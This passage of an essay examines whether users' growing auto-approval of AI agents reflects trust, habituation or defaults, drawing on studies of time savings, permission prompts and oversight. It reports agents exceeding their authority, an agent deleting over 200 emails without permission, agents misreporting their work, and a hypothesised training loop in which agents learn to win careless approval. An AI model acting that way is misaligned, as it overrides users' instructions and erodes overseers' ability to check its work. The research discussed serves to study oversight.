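Majority rule can also harm the people who use agents. Between 45% and 54% of people in the Rutgers survey would bar AI altogether from the decisions it asked about, and most of them would lose little if they got their way. Mitchell and colleagues mention an agent that could help a blind person through a busy staircase. A rule that slowed it down might seem harmless to sighted voters, but it would burden a blind user who hadn't agreed to it, so the consent argument applies to users too.

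A ban can also hurt people without their knowing it. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. A client who loses a booking because an agent made a mistake can complain, but a client who never gets a reply because a regulation kept the photographer busy approving emails probably won't blame the regulation. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the most autonomous assistant seemed to benefit other players as well as its user, and a rule against it would have deprived those players of that gain.

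A right to deal with a human meets these objections better than a ban does, because people who prefer the machine can still use it. But a benefits office has to pay someone to answer, and other claimants may wait longer as a result.

### What voters would need to know

Even if the decision belongs to the public, voters cannot make it well without usage data. Suppose a legislature is considering mandatory approval for any agent payment over $100. If most experienced users already have their agents ask before making such payments, the rule would barely inconvenience them and would mainly restrain a careless minority. If nearly all have turned approval off, the rule would be a significant burden, and many would look for ways around it or approve payments without reading the details. The legislature would also need to know how often approvals stop a real mistake, and how many of those mistakes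 would have hurt someone other than the user.

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible is useful but incomplete. It doesn't distinguish an agent that deletes its user's own files from one that cancels a stranger's appointment, and voters have a much stronger claim to a say over the second.

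## Whether users know what their agents do and what they gain

People choose based on what they believe, so voters can learn what users want from usage data only if users are roughly right about what their agents do and how much they gain. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that people often overestimate how much time AI saves them and miss some of what agents do wrong.

Most research on time savings compares using AI with not using it, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people are right to let an agent act without approval.

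### How much time AI saves

People can be badly wrong about small, familiar jobs. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 participants, using tasks that take under five minutes without help, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or summarising a short passage. In the second experiment, one group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. A second group then did the tasks, randomly assigned to use the chatbot or work alone.

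| Average time per task | Alone | With the chatbot | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual saving was too small to distinguish from zero. On the easier version of each task, the chatbot made people about ten seconds slower. Participants predicted their own speed well but underestimated how long it takes to use a chatbot. Writing the prompt alone took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than they had predicted for the whole task.

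The third experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Some participants had to do two tasks with the chatbot and others had to do two alone. Everyone then chose whether to use the chatbot on two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was. This counts against the claim that people who keep using a product have tested it and found it worthwhile, because here using the chatbot led people to use it more even though it saved them no time.

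The result may not last, since Yu and colleagues measured it within a single session and mention inertia as a possible explanation. The participants also had no particular reason to hurry. The size of the error probably doesn't carry over to agents, because a minute spent writing instructions cancels the benefit on a one-minute task but hardly matters if the agent then works for an hour.

People may also want something other than speed. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,237 people. AI again saved no time, but participants found the work less effortful with it. AI also reduced effort in Yu and colleagues' second experiment, by about two-thirds as much as people had predicted. People who use AI because it makes work easier may be choosing sensibly, even if they tell researchers that it is faster.

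### What happened to METR's programmers

Professional programmers made a similar mistake about their own work in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

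Nobody had to use AI on those tasks, so developers who realised it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism as a likely cause of the slowdown. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they understood the work but misjudged the tool. Developers can easily keep making this error because they do each task only once, with or without AI, and never find out how long it would have taken the other way.

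The trial is now mainly of historical interest. It tested old tools on large, mature projects that the developers knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it. Earlier trials, with even older tools, had found gains. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review, cites trials at three firms in which 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks with AI, with novices gaining most. (Completed tasks are an imperfect measure, because people may split the same work into smaller pieces.)

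METR started a new trial with newer tools in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful.

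In the tasks that remained, the ten developers who had returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were an estimated 4% faster. Both margins of error include no effect, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones. METR thinks that the true gains were probably larger and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

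The refusals look like a strong revealed preference, because developers turned down paid work rather than give up AI for half of it. However, METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The Next Web is more critical of developers who won't work without AI, writing that "The dependency has outpaced the evidence." METR's explanation seems more likely, given how much the tools had improved. But the refusals cannot settle whether AI helps, since the developers in the first trial were also convinced that it helped them. If enough people refuse to work without a tool, researchers also lose the comparison they need to find out whether it works.

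People's estimates have continued to grow. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people can use AI to quickly produce things of little value, such as an elaborate dashboard for a researcher's data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

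So technical workers are probably right that AI now helps them and wrong about how much. Knowing only that it helps may be enough to decide whether to use it, since a programmer who is 30% faster and thinks she is three times as fast would keep her agent if she learned the truth. It is less adequate for deciding how much checking to give up, because she has to weigh the time she saves against the errors she might let through.

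### What agents do beyond their instructions

To judge those errors, users need to know how often an agent does something they never asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that the instruction did not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and look for help on a forum. If the agent posts on the forum from the user's account, it has exceeded its authority, even if it also finds the right fix.

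Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks for agents. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done could easily have missed the problem.

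Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around known failures, so the figure is not an everyday rate. Their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one is true only of similar tasks. They also left the unauthorised action technically possible, whereas a commercial product might block it. But they counted only the actions on their lists, so they may have missed other violations.

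GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the three frameworks and 19% in the third, so someone who has learned to trust a model in one product can't assume that it will behave the same way in another. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, but they did not randomly assign which agents consulted the user, so consulting may not be the cause.

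*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. A company with thousands of agents could be counted in the 65% because of a single incident, so the survey doesn't show how often agents overstep.

Summer Yue is a director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to help make AI do what people intend. In February 2026, she was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to manage her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. Dataconomy reports that the much larger volume of mail triggered a process that removed this instruction, and that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue wrote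 that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Fortune, 2026).

Yue had first tried the agent somewhere harmless, as a careful user should. But the test inbox was too small to trigger the failure, so she could not have learned of it from weeks of good results there. Her case shows that a user can have plenty of experience with an agent but none in the conditions that make it fail, though one incident cannot show how common such failures are.

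### Regrets about work done well

Users can also discover that they have granted an agent more authority than they meant to. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, one of which was to write and send an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing a preview. All 20 students raised this as a concern, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked first.

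One student admitted that he had told the agent to send the email but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". He had given the instruction without picturing what would happen when the agent followed it. His usage data would show a user who chose to let an agent send email unsupervised. The study was small, its documents were fake and no real professor was waiting for the email, so the students' regret might be stronger or weaker in ordinary life.

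*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and sorted the failures users described into 23 types, including agents that exceeded their authority, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without making progress. The study then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples by how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. The failures that participants considered most serious were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

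If they are right, a user's own count of failures is misleading, because it includes trivial failures and leaves out some of the worst. For example, fewer participants said they had experienced exposure of sensitive information than any other failure. Such exposure may be rare, or users may seldom find out about it. Mittal and colleagues also found that people forgot many kinds of failure until they saw an example. However, all of this relies on what users think they would notice, and the researchers did not plant failures to see who caught them.

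### Satisfaction as a signal

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users can give high ratings to conversations that put them at risk. Companies often use such ratings to judge whether a product serves people well. The study used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead the user to false beliefs about the world, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. In some conversations, for instance, users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

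Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When there was evidence that the harm had actually happened, ratings fell below average for conversations in which users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings did not show the same drop when users had come to believe something false. That makes sense, because a person who has accepted a conspiracy theory thinks she has learned something and, unlike a person who regrets a message, doesn't know that anything went wrong.

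Sharma and colleagues studied a chatbot, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. They also allow that some people may like to defer to an AI. Still, the same problem could affect agents. The photographer might give her agent five stars for confidently reporting that every client is happy, and she would have no reason to lower the rating unless a client told her otherwise.

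### Why experience may not correct a mistake

Rare errors are hard to learn about from personal experience. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent gets one non-refundable train ticket in 100 wrong. The chance that a user's first 40 tickets are all correct is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

Two users in three would see no wrong tickets in 40 and might reasonably conclude that the agent doesn't make this mistake. The others would see at least one and might think the error at least two and a half times as common as it is. If those users turned their permission prompts back on, the people still using auto-approve would be the ones who had been lucky. A user would need about 300 correct tickets in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. At one ticket a day, that would take ten months, and by then the developer might well have replaced the model.

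Other errors are common but take a long time to cause trouble. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. This doesn't prove that the problems outweigh the benefits, since a small number can grow quickly and remain small. But a programmer benefits from the faster work right away, and when a bug appears months later, she may not connect it with her decision to let the agent work alone.

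Some mistakes are visible immediately, but only to an expert. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* cites research in which people with AI assistance wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. Insecure code usually runs normally until someone attacks it. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which people who couldn't program often missed critical flaws in an AI's data analysis, even after a warning that the AI makes mistakes. This is a particular problem with agents because people have the most to gain from delegating work they can't do themselves.

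### What users do learn

Users are better informed than these findings suggest in at least three respects. First, they can judge the quality of work they can test. The developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of code it wrote. They were wrong about their speed, but they could still recognize bad code. A programmer can also write tests that run after every change, which lets her catch many errors without watching the agent.

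Users also seem to know where a mistake would hurt them. Students in Pochampally and colleagues' study rated how much they wanted OpenClaw to ask before acting, on a five-point scale. The average was 4.65 for sending an email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, which included finding a date in a file and planning a schedule. None of the students had used OpenClaw before, so they had little idea how often it went wrong, but they understood that they could ignore a bad schedule and couldn't take back an email. Personal agents make very few purchases, which may reflect similar judgement, although many people may just find it quicker to order for themselves.

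Bad experiences make people more careful, too. Mittal and colleagues begin with a Reddit user who "babysits" a coding agent because it often strays from instructions, making the work take several times longer than doing it alone. Participants who had experienced a particular failure also thought it was easier to notice than other participants did. Perhaps they had learned what to look for, or perhaps people only know they have experienced a failure if it was easy to notice.

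Users can also learn from other people's bad luck, which partly makes up for the difficulty of learning about rare errors. Yue's post had close to 10 million views, so many people heard about a failure that most of them would never have experienced themselves. But the story didn't include how many inboxes OpenClaw had tidied without incident, and some readers may now be too cautious. Someone who gives up on an agent after one frightening story or one bad day may also never find out that a later version is better. Mistaken beliefs can therefore reduce uptake as well as increase it.

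Even experts don't always learn from experience with AI tools. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement in developers' speed over their first 30 to 50 hours with the AI code editor Cursor. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them time.

### Where beliefs should be accurate

Users are most likely to judge an agent correctly when its mistakes happen often enough for them to encounter, appear quickly, affect them directly and take no special knowledge to recognise. Few tasks fully meet all four conditions, and a user may understand one aspect of a task and be wrong about another.

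| Task | What users should learn from experience | What they may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that has good tests | Whether the code does what the tests check | Security flaws, later maintenance and time saved |
| Finding a date or a figure in their own files | Whether the answer is right, if they open the file | Which other files the agent read |
| Answering routine emails | Whether the replies they read are accurate | How many people took offence and never wrote back |
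| Buying travel tickets | How convenient it is | How often an expensive mistake happens |
| Preparing a tax return or a contract | Whether the document looks complete | Whether it is correct |

A programmer who lets an agent edit well-tested code has probably seen it fail dozens of times and knows roughly how much trouble a failure causes. Her decision to stop approving each edit is good evidence that they are reliable enough for her. If she lets the same agent prepare her tax return and hears nothing from the tax office for a year, letting it prepare the next one is very weak evidence that it got the first one right.

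## Whether less checking shows trust or habituation

A programmer's decision to let an agent make edits without her approval is good evidence about the edits only if she was still reading them when she decided. She may have come to trust the agent after months of sound work. Or she may have stopped reading long before she changed the setting, through habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that keeps recurring and rarely matters. Or she may never have changed anything, because the product came with permission prompts turned off. Auto-approval would rise in all three cases, and more than one explanation can apply to the same person.

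### How approving becomes a reflex

In the earlier example, the photographer gets 119 prompts a day about replies and one about a train ticket. At the error rates assumed there, a mistake occurs about once every eight days. At first she reads each prompt in full, but this almost never changes her answer, so she starts to skim, then looks only at the client's name, and eventually approves each prompt as soon as it appears. The prompt for a wrong ticket looks much like the prompt for a right one, so she approves that too.

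Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure is equally consistent with fatigue and careful reading, because a good agent mostly proposes things its user wants. In the table, three imaginary users each see 1,000 prompts and accept 93% of them.

| Imaginary user | Unwanted actions the agent proposes | Unwanted actions she refuses | Acceptable actions she refuses | Unwanted actions she lets through |
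|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and understands everything | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches half of the unwanted actions | 140 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Refuses 7% of prompts at random | 100 | 7 | 63 | 93 |

Anthropic can't tell from the acceptance rate alone which of them real users resemble. It would need to know how many of the proposed actions people would have refused if they had read and understood the prompt.

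Needless prompts also make the useful ones less valuable. In the earlier calculation, a prompt before each $400 ticket saved the photographer $2 on average, because she noticed half of the wrong tickets. Suppose the 119 daily prompts about replies wear her down until she notices only one wrong ticket in ten. The ticket prompt now saves her an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × $400, or 40 cents, and still takes 50 cents' worth of her time. She would be right to turn it off, even though it was worth having while she was alert.

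Some approval prompts give even an alert user little useful information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompting, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts per session they would otherwise have had to answer. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A user who approves such requests without reading them may have correctly learned that reading would not help.

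### Browser warnings as an earlier case

Web browsers have long interrupted people with security warnings that they can click past. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt reviewed the laboratory studies of these warnings and compared them with ordinary use. In one of those studies, *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) showed 100 people a warning that the browser could not verify a website's identity. When the site was their own bank's, 90% clicked past the warning in two of the browsers tested and 55% in the third. But in a similar experiment by other researchers, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through.

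Akhawe and Felt's own data covered more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in May and June 2013. The table shows how often people ignored them.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

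Most people heeded most kinds of warning, so habituation is not inevitable. Warnings about harmful and fake sites were almost always correct, whereas identity warnings often came from harmless mistakes in a site's setup. One would expect this pattern if people keep paying attention to a kind of warning only while it usually matters. Permission prompts are more like the identity warnings, since most appear before actions the user wants.

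Chrome users also clicked past the most common identity error more often and faster than the rarer ones. They ignored 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, which made up over half of the total, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, the figures were 57.4% and 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but they note that a site with an untrusted issuer produces the warning on every visit, so users may have come to expect it. Repetition can both teach users something true about a warning and make them pay less attention to it.

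The difference between the two browsers may come partly from how ignored warnings are counted. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. She ignores one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), although she behaves the same way in both. Claude Code's 93% acceptance rate has the same weakness. A user who turns off prompts for a safe command removes many easy approvals from the count, so her acceptance rate falls even though she is no more careful.

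Requiring extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. In Firefox, 84% of those who made the first two clicks needed to get past an identity warning also made the third. Adding an "are you sure?" to an agent's permission prompts would probably have little effect too.

### What practitioners report

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions and 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined. On other questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they checked less once an agent had proved reliable.

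The interviews include examples of habituation, trust and haste. One practitioner had worried about permissions until the requests became familiar, then "stopped caring". Another had grown more trusting as the tools matured. A third would read nothing with three hours left before a deadline. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that products should not treat it as a lasting preference.

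The 25.2% figure probably underestimates how many people in the sample had stopped paying attention, because someone who approves by reflex may not notice doing it. The respondents were also volunteers, who may care more about permissions than most people do. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they are saving their attention for the actions that could harm them, as a person with well-founded trust would.

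In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because an agent's command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none. They may have known of the problems because they used agents more heavily, but knowing evidently did not make them careful.

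### What users miss when they do check

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what people catch. For *Looks Fine to Me*, they first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about lapses in their oversight. Some had chosen to check less because the task mattered little or the AI had done well so far. One said of checking less, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good". Others had noticed a lapse only afterwards, for instance when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

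In the experiment that followed, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

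In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but many ran tests that could not have exposed the problem. For example, one defect made a billing program ignore refunds, and rerunning the task's sample bill would not have shown it. People can therefore check an agent's work, feel sure of it and still be wrong, so their confidence is weak evidence that the agent deserves their trust.

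A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that a single success is enough to make people relax. The tasks were also short exercises with nothing at stake, and some participants said they would have checked more if the work had mattered.

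People can also approve actions they should refuse even when they aren't tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven, though 18 prompts are too few to wear most people out. Another group, who set rules in advance, saw only about 11 prompts each but let through roughly 60%, mostly by approving them when asked. The groups' tasks differed in other ways, but the number of prompts doesn't easily explain the result. Some participants may have thought the extra actions were helpful or not realised that nobody had asked for them.

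Habituation should be easier to detect in records of real work over several months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

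Yu and colleagues think this pattern fits habituation better than well-founded trust, because a reviewer who trusted the agents more would still have inspected their code as closely. This is not a strong reason, since reviewers usually comment when they find something to question, and better code would draw fewer comments even from someone who read every line. All the main agents in the data were updated in 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The records show that reviewers approved more and commented less, but not why.

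### The irony of automation

Less practice at checking can also make people worse at it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply to agents an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, and the less able the operator is to step in when the system fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". People have the same worry about drivers supervising cars that mostly steer themselves.

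On this view, users can have good reason to trust an agent at first, then keep trusting it after they have lost the ability to judge whether they still should. For instance, if the photographer has forgotten her own pricing rules, the agent's quotes may look fine to her even when they are too low.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a way in which careless approval could change the agent itself:

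1. A tired user approves a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim.
2. The developer counts the approval as a sign of good work and uses it in training.
3. The next version produces more summaries of that kind and raises fewer awkward questions.
4. Users find it still easier to approve without thinking, and the approvals go back into training.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval instead of carefully checked, correct work. Approval rates would then rise partly because the agent had become better at getting approval. The paper presents the loop as a risk but does not show that it has occurred in any product. It suggests that developers guard against the loop by comparing approvals with independent measures of how well people check.

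Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give three replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. First, a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a long plan already under way. Second, users already report fading attention, and an early brain-recording study found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adjust, and some improvements in reasoning make certain errors more common.

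The first reply is the most persuasive, because following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a page of results. Brain activity during essay-writing has little bearing on whether someone will notice a wrong payment. Rapid progress could also help users if newer agents make fewer mistakes that need catching. There is also some evidence that users adapt. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that rise. If the feedback did help, people using agents at work will seldom benefit in the same way, because nobody tells them what they missed.

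### How a default can create uptake

A vendor can raise auto-approval by making it the default, without changing anyone's trust or attention. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), the classic study of defaults, looked at a large American company where employees originally had to sign up for the 401(k) retirement savings plan. From April 1998, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. Among people who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, 37% took part under the old arrangement and 86% under the new one.

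The default also influenced how much people saved. The company set automatic contributions at 3% of pay, and 76% of participants hired under the new system contributed exactly that. Only about a tenth of earlier participants had chosen 3%, and many had chosen 6% or more. Madrian and Shea calculate that employees who joined only because enrollment was automatic could not account for everyone at 3%, so the default probably led some others to save less than they otherwise would have. They attribute the default's influence partly to inertia and partly to employees taking it as the company's advice.

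If people treated agents' settings the way they treat pension defaults, a vendor could raise auto-approval among new users from 37% to 86% by changing the default, then cite the 86% as proof of demand. The comparison is imperfect because an ask-first default is harder to forget than an auto-approve one. A user whose agent asks first is interrupted dozens of times a day, which gives her a constant reason to change the setting. If her agent auto-approves, she may not think about the setting until something goes wrong. We should therefore expect more people to switch away from an ask-first default than from an auto-approve one, even if equal numbers would prefer each after thinking about it.

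Claude Code asked for permission by default until August 2026, so inertia cannot explain why users turned off prompts before then, although fatigue can. Users who now start in auto mode and stay there may be taking the default as advice. That is reasonable, since Anthropic has seen far more sessions than they have, but it would mean that the number of people using the mode mainly reflects Anthropic's opinion of it.

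Anthropic built auto mode partly in response to approval fatigue. When it introduced the mode, it tested the automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something its user had not authorised. The check missed 17% of them. Anthropic said the mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping prompts but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved each action carefully. Whether auto mode is a good default therefore depends on how closely people were reading the prompts it replaced.

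### The evidence for trust

Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than newcomers do, which is the main evidence that they are still paying attention, but interruptions show only that users are watching some of what the agent does. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. A programmer who notices that the agent is redesigning the wrong page can still approve a command that uploads her passwords.

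Users also have good reasons to check less in some settings. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission when the agent was in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake can do little damage. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for firm limits on agents, visibility into their actions or a way to undo those actions. These developers still care what the agent does, but they want controls that take less of their attention.

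Habituation probably explains much of why users approve familiar, repetitive prompts, while trust plays a larger part when they let an agent finish before inspecting the result. None of these studies measures how much each contributes to the rise in auto-approval.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Trust, habituation and defaults predict different behaviour, and vendors could observe most of it.

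| Observation | Well-founded trust | Habituation | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading prompts | Falls for routine actions but not for risky ones | Falls for both | Falls for neither |
| Errors that researchers plant | Users still catch the serious ones | Users miss more after a long run of harmless prompts | Users who still see prompts catch as many as before |
| A change of default | Users who preferred the old setting go back to it | Users leave ask-first once its prompts become tedious | Most users keep whichever setting they start with |

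Reading time is the easiest of these to record. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest checking whether it drops while approval rates stay the same, or fails to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. Somebody other than the user would have to rate each action's risk. The records would also need to separate reading from waiting. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the typical time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code sat in a queue for longer.

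Planted errors measure attention more directly. A vendor could occasionally ask a user to approve an action she should refuse, and block the action if she approved it. To isolate habituation, researchers could show some users the bad request at the start of a session and others the same request after a hundred harmless ones. If the second group approved it more often, repetition would be the likely cause. If both groups approved it equally often, the prompt might be unclear or users might not object to the action, and researchers could ask them which. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

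The best test of the effect of defaults would be to assign new users at random to ask-first or auto-approve, make switching easy and compare their settings some months later. If the two groups ended up with similar settings, users' preferences would have outweighed the default. If the groups stayed far apart, as the pension savers did, uptake would mostly reflect the vendor's choice of default. Anthropic's change in August 2026 did not assign users at random, but the share of long-standing users who switched back to manual approval would still be informative.

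A vendor could also offer people who use auto-approve a setting that requires approval only for a few risky actions, such as deleting files or spending money. People who had only grown tired of needless prompts might welcome it, but those who trust the agent with everything would have little reason to accept.

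## Costs to others and pressure to keep up: social media and AI

A user who understands her agent, reads its prompts and trusts it for good reasons can still leave people worse off overall by using it. The agent's mistakes may harm others more than its work benefits her. Her choice may also put pressure on people who would rather not use an agent, because they fall behind her without one. Uptake then grows partly because it has already grown, and even a very popular product may have many users who wish it didn't exist. Economists have found good evidence of this kind of pressure in social media.

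### Quitting alone and quitting together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which American college students put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Each student responded to a series of offers that narrowed the price to a $20 range. The researchers said they might carry out one of the offers, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

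Students who used the platform put a monetary value on three situations: quitting while everybody else stayed, quitting when the researchers had also offered every other participating student at their university money to quit, and all participating students quitting together. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later brief by the same researchers, gives the average values.

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
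|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| Quitting when the others have offers to quit | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 90% of users placed a positive value on the platform when they imagined quitting alone, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on having it on campus.

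These answers are consistent because they compare using the platform with two different alternatives. Write u(1, X) for what a person gets from using a free product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for what she gets from staying off it. Then

value of using it while others do = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of using it compared with a world where nobody does = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Most studies of consumer surplus measure only the first of these values. The values are equal if non-users don't care how many other people use the product, as is roughly true of a brand of toothpaste, but they differ if not using it becomes more unpleasant as more people join.

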